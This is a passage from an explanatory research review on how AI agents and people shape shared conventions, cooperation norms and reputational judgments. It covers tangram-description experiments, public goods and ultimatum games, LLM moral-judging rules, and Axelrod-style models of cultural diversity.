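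These results rest on very little data. Chen and colleagues recruited 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 people for the five conditions, exactly enough to fill the human places in one group per condition. Members of a group influence one another for 40 rounds, so they are not independent observations, and the very small p-values overstate the evidence. Two all-human groups might also have differed by 8%. The evidence for the dip at one third is stronger, because two more groups with eight agents running the same model, under different instructions, also ended with low agreement.

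Changes in the proportion of mixed pairs, those with one person and one agent, could explain part of the pattern. Mixed pairs make up 23% of all pairs when there are 3 agents, 46% with 8, 52% with 12 and 39% with 18. If people and agents ignored each other, and similarity were 0.8 among people and among agents but 0.4 between the two, average agreement would be 0.71, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.64. Agreement could therefore dip in the middle even if neither side influenced the other. The recovery at 75% agents is also ambiguous, because more than half of the pairs consist of two agents, and agents resemble one another from the start. The separate measure of how far each side moved is better evidence that people joined the agents.

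### Why people moved further

Before anyone had interacted, the agents' descriptions were already much more alike than people's. The agents were copies of one model and so shared a prior, like the machines in the learning chains. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in pairs of GPT-5 agents. About 98% of the agents' turns shared wording with their partner's, and the figure was the same for agents from different pairs, which had never interacted. Among people, about one turn in five shared wording with a real partner's, and hardly any did with a stranger's. The agents' turns were about eight times as long as people's, which makes some overlap almost inevitable.

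The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment also changed less during the game. In the first half, people adopted more of their partners' wording than agents did. Both then became more consistent, but similarity to their own previous sentence rose by 0.143 for people and only 0.059 for agents. These two differences reinforce each other. Someone who meets several agents hears much the same description each time, while an agent that meets several people hears a different one each time, so only the person has consistent wording to adopt.

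Two details of the set-up may have exaggerated the asymmetry. The participants came from universities in China and wrote in English, so they may have deferred to the agents' fluent sentences. The agents' instructions also described a game with a single partner, "Player 2", although the partner changed every round.

A traffic game with more groups supports the idea that people adapt to agents that act alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran 24 groups of 20 members, mixing people with agents running GPT-5.4 mini. Eight groups had 5 agents, eight had 10 and eight had 15. Members repeatedly chose between two roads, each of which became slower as more members used it. A daily message named the road that had been less crowded and warned that many drivers might switch to it. The agents almost always avoided that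 road, even when it was much faster. In groups with 15 agents, the share of people who took it rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten. People in those groups averaged 44 minutes per journey, while agents averaged 80.

Players do better in this game by differing from the majority, whereas in the description game they do better by matching it. People adjusted to the agents' fixed behaviour in both games, so this tendency can spread the agents' convention or lead people away from it. How rigidly the agents behave depends on the model. In all-agent groups, the same warning made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the named road more often, but neither settled permanently on one road.

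### Accommodating, persistent and weaker agents

Chen and colleagues then kept the number of agents at eight and changed how they behaved. They scored the agents' contribution to the final description by its words and by its ideas, which they measured by grouping similar descriptions into clusters. The scores correct for the number of agents and people, so 50% means equal contributions per head. Chen and colleagues write that the eight agents contributed 60.7% of the final words, but this score means that an agent used those words early on about 1.5 times as often as a person did. The agents' actual share of early uses was nearer 44%. They scored only about 36% on ideas, so people still contributed more ideas per head. In the group with 18 agents, the agents scored 100% on ideas.

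| Eight agents out of 24 | Agreement | Ideas score divided by words score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.534 | 0.60 |
| Told to imitate their partners | No significant change | 0.34 |
| Told to keep their own wording | About 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Smaller model | 0.725 | 0.46 |

The persistent agents behaved somewhat like a committed minority. They had more influence on the ideas, but the group agreed less, because eight agents were too few to persuade everyone within 40 rounds. The result for accommodating agents is more surprising, since imitation might be expected to help a group agree. One possible reason is that an agent imitating its latest partner copies a random member of the group, and random copying, unlike conformist copying, gives no push towards agreement.

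Agreement rose by more than a third when the agents used the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL instead of the 32-billion-parameter version. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model not keeping its wording consistent, which left people free to agree among themselves. But 57% of pairs in such a group include at least one agent, so agents that kept changing their wording should have lowered average agreement. The smaller model may instead have followed people's wording more closely. The difference could also be due to chance, since each model was tested in only one group.

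All the agents came from one model family that is well behind current models. Chen and colleagues expect the three regimes to appear with other models but say the shares at which each regime begins may differ. No group consisted entirely of agents, so it's unknown how strongly these agents would have agreed on their own.

### From analogies to geometry

The human-led group, with 3 agents, and the agent-led group, with 18, reached similar levels of agreement on very different descriptions. Typical words were "rabbit" and "sit" in the human-led group, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in the agent-led one. An LLM rated every description from the last five rounds on scales from 0 to 1. Descriptions in the human-led group scored 0.80 for comparing the figure to something in the real world, against 0.05 in the agent-led group. They also scored higher for treating the figure as a whole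 instead of a set of parts (0.69 against 0.35) and for describing an action (0.39 against zero). Ratings by two other LLMs showed differences between the groups in the same direction.

This is the best supported of Chen and colleagues' findings because another team found the same contrast with a different model. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe several tangrams to each other. Analogies made up 68% of descriptions in human pairs and 5% in pairs of GPT-5 agents, which mostly used geometry or a mixture of geometry and analogy.

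Chen and colleagues argue that geometric descriptions are less efficient and harder for newcomers to pick up. They base this on earlier research and did not add new members to their own groups. The claim is plausible for human newcomers, but a new agent might find "triangle" easier to adopt than "rabbit".

### Whether people resist partners they take for AI

After the game, people rated how far they agreed with the group's final description. Those in the group with 18 agents agreed significantly less than those in the group with 3. People can therefore follow a convention that they don't endorse, which a measure of agreement between sentences doesn't reveal. The six people in the group with 18 agents had seen their own ideas lose, and they might have agreed just as little if the majority had been 18 other people instead of AI.

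Chen and colleagues also showed each person nine of their earlier exchanges and asked whether the partner had been human or AI, and how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. People were more willing when the description resembled their own or was close to the group's average. Willingness was 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale when they thought the partner was AI, but in the group with 18 agents this difference disappeared and even reversed. Chen and colleagues conclude that pressure to conform overcomes people's initial resistance as the number of agents grows.

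The evidence for this explanation is weak. The 495 ratings come from only 55 people, but the analysis treats them as independent, and the reversal depends on six people. The ratings were also collected after the game and record only what people said they would do. Most importantly, people guessed who was AI from the descriptions. If they disliked geometric descriptions and also took them as a sign of AI, willingness would be lower for partners they thought were AI, even if nobody objected to AI. Showing people the same sentence under different labels would distinguish between these explanations.

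By contrast, *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews experiments in which speakers adopted more of a partner's wording when they believed the partner was a computer or was less able to understand them, such as a child or a non-native speaker. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a puzzle task in which only the AI model, GPT-4.1, could see the pieces' ID numbers. Once it had mentioned them, people often used the numbers too, apparently to make sure that it understood. So people may adopt an AI system's wording because they think it needs help understanding, even if they wouldn't choose that wording for themselves.

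Both motives could weaken or strengthen when the content matters to people. Nobody is offended by how someone describes a tangram, and a shared description of one is a convention, not a social norm. People who judge AI-written condolences harshly might conform to a majority of agents much more slowly.

### People and LLMs in pairs

Jones and colleagues found that a person and an agent agree poorly when they have only each other to listen to, although they should be able to agree if people adapt to agents. In 50 rounds, one partner described one of ten tangrams and the other tried to pick it out, and then they swapped roles. Nobody told the 109 participants whether their partner was human.

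| Pair | Correct choices, first and last ten rounds | Words per description, first and last ten rounds | Word overlap with the pair's previous description of the figure, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81%, 93% | 20, 6 | 0.43 |
| Two GPT-5 agents | 56%, 99% | 58, 56 | About twice as high |
| One of each | 54%, about 70% | About 30 at the end | 0.30 |

People developed short names such as "the ice skater", while agents settled on long, stable descriptions. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that the agent did not adopt. Agents also failed to learn from success with people. When paired with another agent, GPT-5 reused more of a description that had worked than of one that had failed, but with a human partner the difference was not significant.

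Jones and colleagues then told the agent to use analogies and keep its descriptions very short. Its messages became as short as people's, and 59% of its partners thought it was human, up from 12%. Yet mixed pairs still made far more mistakes than human pairs, while two agents with the same instructions did very well together. Differences in style and people's suspicion of AI can therefore explain only a small part of the mixed pairs' extra mistakes. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need compatible ways of seeing the figures, so that a description that seems obvious to one also makes sense to the other.

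For agents, compatibility may depend on running the same model. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used pictures of baskets instead of tangrams. Only human pairs became more accurate over four rounds. The accuracy of GPT-5.2 pairs fell from 92% to 77%, and most pairings of GPT-5.2 with Gemini or Claude ended at 50% or lower, although the researchers ran each of these mixed pairings at most twice. A forum with agents from several companies might therefore lack the single cluster of similar descriptions that attracted people in Chen and colleagues' groups.

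The fall in accuracy for identical agents seems to contradict the 99% accuracy that Jones and colleagues found. Members of both teams investigated this apparent conflict in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). When they gave agents the pictures from all earlier rounds, accuracy was high under both teams' styles of instruction. Agents used far fewer words when told explicitly to shorten their descriptions, but stayed wordy when told only to be informative and concise. How well agents form conventions with one another therefore depends partly on what they can remember and on their developers' instructions.

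### A label that made no difference

The studies so far concern wording. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tests whether people are less willing to cooperate when they believe a member of their group is AI. In its public goods game, each of four players received 100 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers increased the pot by half and divided it equally, so each token contributed returned only 0.375 tokens to its contributor but 1.5 tokens to the group.

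Mutzner and colleagues put three people in each group with a simple program, which they described as either a human or an AI player. The program always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Over ten rounds, the 236 participants' contributions fell from about 40–50 tokens to 30–40, as usually happens in such games. The label changed the average contribution by an estimated 0.4 tokens, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens. The label also did not significantly affect how appropriate people rated various contributions or whether they cooperated in a later one-to-one game. The researchers had predicted that an AI label would reduce cooperation.

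The most likely reason is that players saw only the group's total contribution. They could not tell what the supposed AI player had given, so they had no basis for blaming or rewarding it. Even the program's strategy had no clear effect. Mutzner and colleagues estimate that a player gave about 0.14 tokens more for each one-token increase in the others' average contribution. If the program gave 100 tokens instead of none, that average would rise by 33, and each person would give only about 5 tokens more in the next round.

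The experiment by Mutzner and colleagues shows that an AI label alone need not weaken a norm of cooperation, but it doesn't show that people treat AI and human partners alike when they can see what each one does. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that a human majority may have protected cooperation in their groups, and they cite other experiments in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines.

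### What one model would need to explain all three results

Ordinary conformist copying cannot produce Chen and colleagues' three regimes, because the whole group would adopt the larger side's description, and a group with eight agents would therefore agree on the human one. The model has to make it harder for descriptions to spread between people and agents.

A small extension, devised for this reference, does so with one extra parameter, d. People start with one description and agents with another, and everyone follows the conformist rule with a = 2. Each member counts a description from the other group as a fraction d of one from their own. In the earlier model of a frozen AI source, people abandoned their convention when the AI's weight exceeded about 0.17. By the same calculation, the smaller group abandons its description when d times the ratio of the larger group's size to the smaller's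 exceeds about 0.21.

| AI agents | Ratio of the larger side to the smaller | Ratio × d, for d = 0.1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 0.7 | Agents adopt people's description |
| 33.3% | 2 | 0.2 | The group stays divided |
| 50% | 1 | 0.1 | The group stays divided |
| 75% | 3 | 0.3 | People adopt the agents' description |

The model reproduces the three regimes only if d is between about 0.07 and 0.10. Above that range, the group with eight agents would agree, and below it, the group with 18 would stay divided. Five single groups are too few to establish d that precisely. The model also treats people and agents alike, so it does not explain why people moved further than agents at 33% and 50%. To explain that, agents would have to change more slowly than people or give people's descriptions less weight than people give theirs.

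The other two experiments indicate that d mainly reflects how well a description fits the listener's own way of seeing the figure. If d were only a reluctance to follow AI, mixed pairs should have done nearly as well as human pairs once most people took the agent for a human, but they did not. Neither poor fit nor reluctance to follow AI can matter in the public goods game, because a contribution of 40 tokens means the same to everybody and players cannot tell who gave what.

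A model that covers all three experiments therefore has to separately represent how well a variant fits each kind of member, how much people discount a partner they believe to be AI, and whether they can see who did what. It would predict that the AI label starts to matter in the public goods game once players can see each individual's contribution. Mutzner and colleagues also propose testing this.

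## AI models as judges of good and bad conduct

Players in the public goods game of the previous section couldn't see who gave what, so nobody could earn a good reputation by giving. When conduct is visible, people can choose to help those who have helped others, which researchers call indirect reciprocity. It can sustain cooperation between strangers who never meet again, but it requires a rule for deciding who deserves a good reputation. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a friend behaved badly gets part of that rule from the chatbot. LLMs differ mainly in how they judge people who help or refuse someone with a bad reputation. In simulations, that difference can determine whether people nearly always cooperate or rarely do. However, the simulations assume that everybody adopts the AI's rule and that the rule never changes.

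### Four ways to award a reputation

The standard model is the donation game. A donor can give up an amount c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. For example, Ben could spend an hour to save Carla five. Everyone is better off if everyone helps, but each donor does better by refusing. Observers then judge the donor good or bad. The literature calls the rule they use a "social norm", but this report calls it a "judging rule" because it uses "social norm" to mean a behaviour.

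The four best-known rules all approve of helping a person in good standing and disapprove of refusing to help one. But suppose Carla has a bad reputation because she never helps anyone.

| Judging rule | If Ben helps Carla, he is | If Ben refuses, he is | Predicted cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image score | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
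| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

The last column gives the long-run probability that a donor helps in the simulations from *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025). The simulated population has 100 people, each of whom always helps, never helps, or helps only people in good standing. From time to time, someone compares payoffs with a randomly chosen person and may copy that person's strategy. The probability of copying is 50% if the two earn the same, 73% if the other person earns 1 more, and 95% if the other person earns 3 more. Occasionally someone adopts a random strategy instead. Donors who mean to help fail to do so 1% of the time, and observers misremember 1% of reputations. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5.

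These small errors explain much of the difference between the rules. When a mistake gives someone a bad reputation, discriminators refuse to help that person. Under image score and shunning, refusing gives the discriminators a bad reputation too, so others refuse to help them in turn. According to the formulas of Pires and colleagues, only 34% of a population of discriminators would be in good standing under either of these rules, compared with 98% under stern judging or simple standing.

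Under image score, someone who always helps keeps a good reputation and earns about 3.9 in such a population, while a discriminator earns 1.3. People therefore switch to helping everyone, and those who never help can then exploit them. Stern judging prevents this by giving a bad reputation to people who help the undeserving, so discriminators earn about 0.11 more than unconditional helpers. Under simple standing the advantage is only 0.02, small enough for unconditional helpers to become common by chance.

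Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that stern judging emerged by itself in a model where selection acted on groups as well as individuals. An LLM's judging rule is instead a by-product of training.

### How 21 LLMs judge

Pires and colleagues gave 21 LLMs the same 43,200 prompts. Each prompt described a donor who helped or refused to help a recipient, told the model its previous opinion of the recipient, and asked for a one-word opinion of the donor, "good" or "bad". The names, wording and kind of help varied.

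The models largely agreed when the recipient was good. Nineteen almost always approved of helping, and all but one approved of refusing to help in at most 25% of cases. The exception, Llama 2 7B, approved of almost everything. When the recipient was bad, the models disagreed widely.

| Model | Approves of helping a bad person | Approves of refusing a bad person | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96% | 14% | Image score |
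| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 69% | Simple standing |
| Grok 2 | 72% | 51% | None |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46% | 1% | Between image score and shunning |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 83% | Stern judging |

In most model families, newer and larger versions moved from image score towards simple standing, which improves predicted cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model whose rule could bring cooperation to its maximum.

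For the other rules, the model's formulas imply that unconditional helpers gain the advantage in a population of discriminators if helping a bad person is more likely to earn approval than refusing, by a margin above roughly c/b. That limit is 21 percentage points with the values used here. Only four of the 21 LLMs stay below it: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B still fails because it approves of people who never help. Grok 2 exceeds the limit by one point, which fits the high cooperation that Pires and colleagues found under its rule. GPT-4o's margin is 31 points. It also approves of 20% of refusals to help good people, and the researchers attribute its low predicted cooperation to this.

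Approval varied considerably around these averages. Changing the gender or region that the names suggested shifted approval by up to almost 10%. On average, models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad person when the prompt named a concrete need and spelled out the costs and benefits than when it was vague. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to answer, especially when the donor had refused to help. The researchers excluded those responses, so the figures for these two models describe only the cases they judged.

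### When people disagree about reputations

The first table shows cooperation levels when everyone shares the same opinion of each person, as they would if a platform published a single score. When people hold private opinions, the ranking reverses. Llama 3.3 70B's rule then produces almost no cooperation, while rules close to image score still support a moderate amount.

Suppose Ann and Dev are both stern judges, but Ann thinks Carla is bad and Dev thinks she is good. If Ben refuses to help Carla, Ann approves of him and Dev disapproves, so they now disagree about Ben as well. As such disagreements spread, the formulas put everyone's chance of being seen as good at 50%, including those who never help. Reputations then carry no information, and refusing to help becomes the most profitable strategy. Image score avoids this because it ignores what people think of Carla.

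The disagreement could persist even if everyone consulted the same chatbot. Ann and Dev would each describe Carla as they see her and could get opposite verdicts on Ben. The outcome depends on whether the AI keeps a shared record of reputations or only applies a rule to what each user tells it.

### Changing the rule with a prompt

Pires and colleagues also tested whether an extra instruction could change the rules four models used to judge conduct. One instruction told the model that its opinion could affect whether others help, and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of helping a bad person rose from 62% to 87%, and its approval of refusing to help one fell from 70% to 44%. The other three models' approval of refusing also fell, but by no more than six percentage points.

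This moved the models towards image score, a change that would make sense only if opinions were private. When reputations are public, image score supports about half as much cooperation as stern judging. An LLM can therefore respond to a goal by applying a rule that serves that goal badly, perhaps because praising every act of help seems the obvious way to encourage helping.

The remaining instructions had less consistent effects. Asking the models whether their opinion clearly rewarded cooperation and discouraged refusal made all four judge refusals to help a bad person more harshly. Asking what they would have done in the donor's place made Phi-4 approve of such refusals more often (84%, up from 53%) but Qwen 2.5 7B less often. Llama 3.1 8B reacted most strongly to a prompt about what would happen if everyone judged as it did. Its approval of helping a good person fell from 85% to 2%, and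 nobody could earn a good reputation under such a rule.

### Newer models and larger groups

*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are newer than the models above but no longer current. Both models judged players in a three-person public goods game, with the neutral labels X and Y in place of "cooperate" and "defect". They approved of contributing and disapproved of not contributing in almost every situation, which is close to the image score norm.

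This result doesn't fit the trend towards simple standing. The game was more abstract than the earlier stories about people asking for help and had an extra player, so the difference may come from the task. A model's judging rule in one setting is therefore weak evidence about its rule in another.

According to Wei and colleagues, the most robust rules for such groups follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player in good standing should contribute if both others are good, but withhold if exactly one is bad. After the researchers told the LLMs how reputations sustain cooperation, the LLMs became more willing to approve of withholding, mostly when both other players were bad. They approved of it only in a minority of cases when one was bad, which in theory leaves cooperation open to free riders.

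Bad reputations can also persist in group games. In two-person games with a given strategy and judging rule, the share of people in good standing recovers from any starting point. Wei and colleagues found that for three players, 12 of the 128 most robust combinations of strategy and judging rule have a tipping point. If too few people start in good standing, those with bad reputations rarely meet the good partners they need to restore them, and nearly everyone ends up with a bad reputation. This happened only when judges wrongly condemned people much more often than they wrongly approved of them. For an AI judge, the balance between the two kinds of error therefore matters as well as their total.

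### Whether people would adopt the AI's rule

In the model of Pires and colleagues, everyone fully adopts the LLM's verdicts. A calculation made for this reference relaxes that assumption but keeps reputations public. Each verdict comes either from people, who use stern judging, or from an AI model, which uses image score. In a population of discriminators, unconditional helpers gain the advantage only when the AI supplies more than about 60% of the verdicts. An AI judge with a poor rule might therefore do little harm while few people follow it, but much more after a modest rise in use.

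People might also have a reason to follow a central judge. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) modeled following such a judge as a habit that spreads by imitation. The judge was a panel of observers that published a joint verdict on everyone, and 50 discriminators could either use these verdicts or form their own. The researchers introduced one follower and recorded how often the habit spread to all 50, which would happen 2% of the time by chance. The habit often had a higher chance than that of spreading to everyone, because people who share a source disagree less and so refuse one another less often.

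Whether the habit spread depended on the panel as well as the rule. Under stern judging, it spread much more easily if the panel required its members to agree before calling someone good. Under image score, a single judge had no advantage over private opinion, but a lenient panel of two or more did. A group of AI models that vote could therefore have a different effect from a single model using the same rule.

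Once everybody followed the panel, people who judged for themselves could not displace it, because they would sometimes refuse to help someone whom everyone else considered good and lose their own good reputation for it. Under the shunning norm, this held even for strict panels, which support little cooperation. A population can therefore get stuck with a judge that serves it badly. However, the study tested the panel only against private judgement, not against a rival panel with a better rule.

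### Rules that compete and rules that fit

In other models, judging rules compete. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) divides people into "gossip groups" and lets them move to more successful ones. Members of a group share opinions, and each group may have its own rule. Stern judging is the strongest competitor, especially when people interact mostly within their group. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) adds a shared resource that can grow or shrink with people's behaviour. Lenient rules can do well when the resource is poor and fixed, but only strict ones last when it responds to behaviour.

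In these simulations, groups with stern rules grow because their members earn more. AI models with stern rules may not gain users in the same way, because someone choosing a chatbot is unlikely to know how its moral judgements affect cooperation, and may prefer one that approves of what they have already done.

A judging rule also has to fit how people behave. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, evaluated all 1,048,576 combinations of 16 strategies with 65,536 rules, in several kinds of game. In the 1,024 combinations that were both highly stable and highly cooperative, people in good standing helped good partners and refused bad ones, and the rule approved of exactly those who acted as the strategy prescribed. Stern judging fits discriminators in this sense, but simple standing doesn't, because it also approves of people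 who help bad partners.

The mismatch could arise easily if people act by their own strategies but the AI supplies the rule for judging them. Most of the LLMs that Pires and colleagues tested rate helping as good whoever receives it, while discriminators refuse to help people with a bad reputation. Peña and colleagues assumed public reputations and held each rule fixed, so their results do not show whether people or the AI would adjust.

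AI models can also judge conduct without a fixed table. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) let LLM agents post free-form gossip about how others had treated them in a donation game. The agents cooperated more than they did without gossip and gradually excluded persistent defectors. A good-or-bad signal did not fully replace the gossip, which suggests that one-word verdicts leave out part of what a judge contributes. The populations contained no people, and the agents were told to pursue their own interest.

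### AI players that never change

AI can also affect conduct by taking part in the game. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a receiver part of a sum and both get nothing if the receiver refuses. The model has 100 human proposers, who offer either 50% or 10%, and 100 human receivers, who either accept any offer or insist on 50%. The AI agents always make or demand fair offers. Human players imitate successful players in their own role, including AI agents.

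The role AI agents played mattered more than their numbers alone. AI receivers that refused unfair offers could make both human proposers and human receivers fair, because refusals make low offers less profitable. AI proposers that made generous offers could at best make human proposers fair, because they pay strict and lenient receivers alike and so give receivers no reason to become strict.

The share of AI receivers required depended on how strongly payoffs influenced imitation. When payoffs hardly mattered, one AI receiver among 101 was enough, because people copied almost at random and the behavior of the only player that never changed eventually spread to everyone. When payoffs mattered a great deal, Song and colleagues found that about 58 AI receivers were needed, or 37% of all receivers. AI proposers could replace some of these receivers one for one, leaving, for example, 38 proposers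 and 20 receivers.

That figure probably understates what it takes to overturn an established unfair norm. The paper's payoff formula implies that if 58 AI receivers refuse low offers and every human accepts them, a low offer earns 0.57 on average and a fair one 0.50. Fair offers earn more only when there are over 80 AI receivers, or 44% of all receivers. Below that threshold, people who mostly copy higher earners would almost never abandon low offers.

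Song and colleagues also tried AI proposers that offer 50% only to receivers who insist on it and 10% to everyone else. About eight were enough when payoffs mattered a great deal, because these agents directly reward receivers for insisting on 50%. But with eight agents, insisting gives receivers a higher payoff only if more than 68 of the 100 human proposers already make fair offers, so this number, too, is better suited to maintaining a fair norm than establishing one. The agents also need to know in advance what each receiver will accept. Across all the payoffs and selection strengths tested, populations became almost entirely fair in about 50% of cases with these agents, compared with 88% for the unconditional ones. The 88% figure includes populations with up to 100 AI agents on each side, so the comparison favours the unconditional agents.

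### When people's response changes the outcome

The models by Pires and colleagues and Song and colleagues describe influence in one direction, from an unchanging AI to people who adapt. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) adds influence in the other direction. In this model, the AI acts for people instead of judging them. Each person chooses either an AI agent that can only cooperate or one that leaves open whether to cooperate, and the other side can see which agent they chose.

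Some people in the model are selfish, while others are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate with anyone likely to do the same. Suppose each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited, but conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at 6. Without AI, they cooperate only if they make up at least half the population, because they can't recognise one another. A cooperation-only agent makes its user's intentions visible, so cooperation can begin even when conditional cooperators are in the minority.

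Selfish people can see the commitment too, and they exploit it. They earn more, so their share of the population grows and fewer people want the cooperative agent. Eventually nobody uses it, and conditional cooperators are rarer than before it was introduced. A short trial would show that the agent increased cooperation, because the decline comes only later, as the population changes.

The outcome can be different if people can see which agent someone uses and refuse to deal with them. Ao and Wu found an equilibrium in which everybody adopts the cooperative agent and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't, so selfish people gain no advantage. Other equilibria still favour the selfish. Refusing to deal with people who don't adopt the cooperative agent is close to conduct that stern judging approves of, but most of the tested LLMs approve of such conduct less often than they approve of helping.

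## Models in which variety survives or is lost

The refusals in the previous section protected cooperation, but people who don't interact also stop influencing each other, so their customs can stay different. The political scientist Robert Axelrod modeled a milder form of this separation. In simulations, an AI model that talks to everybody can either remove differences in customs or make them permanent, depending mainly on whether it can influence people who have nothing in common with it.

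### How neighbours converge while regions stay different

Axelrod (1997) asked why differences persist if people become more alike when they interact. In his agent-based model, each person has a fixed place on a grid and a list of features, such as language or style of dress. Every feature has the same number of possible variants, which Axelrod calls traits. The model repeats three steps:

1. Pick a person and one of their neighbours at random.
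2. Let them interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they match.
3. If they interact, the person copies the neighbour's variant on one feature where they differ.

The process ends when all neighbours are either identical or completely different. Suppose three people live in a row and follow these customs:

| | Who writes condolence notes | Opening | When the note is sent |
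|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | AI | "My condolences" | Same day |
| Ben | The sender | "My condolences" | After the funeral |
| Carla | The sender | "I'm so sorry" | Within a week |

Ben matches each of his neighbours on one feature, so he has a one-in-three chance of interacting with either when they meet. If he copies Ann and starts using AI, he gives up the only custom he shared with Carla, and now matches Ann on two features and Carla on none. Ann and Ben will eventually become identical, while Carla stays different for good, even though Ben never rejected her.

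If Ann instead copies Ben and starts writing her own notes, all three share a custom. People copy only where they differ, so the three can't lose this custom and keep interacting until they are identical. Across all possible orders of events, the three end up identical 71% of the time, and one stays permanently different the other 29%.

On larger grids, the outcome depends on how likely neighbours are to start with something in common. González-Avella, Eguíluz and colleagues (2007) simulated 2,500 people with five features each in *Information feedback and mass media effects in cultural dynamics*. A single culture took over when each feature had fewer than about 25 variants, and separate regions survived when each had more. Adding features makes a single culture more likely, because neighbours have more chances to match.

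The surviving regions are fragile. González-Avella and colleagues cite earlier work in which occasional random changes broke up the frozen pattern. One accidental match across a border lets two regions influence each other again.

### A broadcaster that reaches everyone

In *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence*, González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci added a broadcaster whose fixed message names one variant for every feature. With probability B, a person attends to the message instead of a neighbour. The message works like a neighbour, so it can influence only people who already match it on at least one feature.

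The model had 2,500 people, with ten features and 35 variants per feature. Without a broadcaster, this population becomes uniform. When B, the strength of the broadcaster's message, was below about 0.05, everyone adopted the message. Above that, the population ended up divided into regions, and the number of regions grew as the message became stronger.

Peres and Fontanari (2011) offer a simple explanation in *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained*. With F features and q variants, the share of people who start with nothing in common with the message is

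(1 − 1/q)^F

This comes to 75% for ten features and 35 variants. The broadcaster cannot influence these people directly, however often it repeats the message. Only their neighbours can bring them within reach, by passing on a variant that matches the message. A stronger message leaves less time for contact between neighbours and makes the people it can influence less like those it can't.

The same thing happens in the row of three. Suppose the message promotes exactly Ann's customs. If everyone listens only to the broadcaster, Ben becomes identical to Ann and Carla is always isolated. If Ben and Carla talk first, Carla may pick up "My condolences" from him, and the broadcaster can then influence her too.

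How divided the population appears depends on the measure. With five features and five variants, Peres and Fontanari found that the largest group always matched the message and contained more than half the population. The other groups had about three members each. By their fitted curve, only about 0.2% of a very large population is outside the largest group when people attend to the message 5% of the time. A count of groups would therefore show a large increase in diversity, while entropy would hardly change. Peres and Fontanari (2009) had already found, in *Mass media destabilizes the cultural homogeneous regime in Axelrod's model*, that such tiny groups survive even under an extremely weak message if the population is large enough. The population divides more with ten features and 35 variants, where the group that matches the message shrinks as B increases.

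A weak message can also unite a population that would otherwise stay divided. In the 2007 simulations, when each feature had 30 variants, a message that people attended to on one in 2,000 occasions reduced the number of regions. It disturbed the frozen borders just enough for neighbours to influence each other again. The message always repeated the population's most common variant of each feature, like the majority-reporting AI model described earlier. A strong message of this kind also divided the population, so retraining an AI model on what most people do would not prevent the division.

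### When an AI model would act like the broadcaster

An AI model could divide a population in this way only if it promoted the same customs to everyone, replaced some of the contact between people, and had no influence on people who share none of those customs. A popular chatbot with a consistent style could meet the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful. People often ask a chatbot about customs they don't know, and it answers in their own language, so they share at least a language with it.

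The result depends on the third condition. In *Effects of Mass Media and Cultural Drift*, the broadcaster can influence anyone, even people who share no feature with its message, and it makes the population more uniform. Real influence probably lies between these extremes. In the tangram experiment, people were more willing to adopt descriptions that resembled their own, but unfamiliar ones may still have had some influence.

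The effect of an AI model that adapts to its users depends on what it adapts, since it might adopt each user's tone and vocabulary while recommending the same custom to all of them. Rodríguez, del Castillo-Mussot and Vázquez (2008), in *Induced cultural globalization by an external vector field*, model a message that always has something in common with every person. If people have enough confidence in the message, the whole population adopts it. Below that level, the population becomes somewhat more uniform but lines up against the message, which they call a "negative publicity" effect.

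An AI model might instead adapt the recommendation itself to each user. If it only repeated each user's own customs, users would have nothing new to copy from it. Under Axelrod's rule, this would slow change without altering where it ends. If people spent half their interactions with such a model, the population would take twice as long to settle.

A third possibility is an AI model that adapts to each community. González-Avella and colleagues simulated local media that repeat the most common variants in a person's immediate neighbourhood. Strong local media could divide a population that would otherwise have become uniform, but weak local media unified a divided population much more effectively than a single global message did. Tailoring an AI model to local customs therefore doesn't guarantee that the differences between communities will last.

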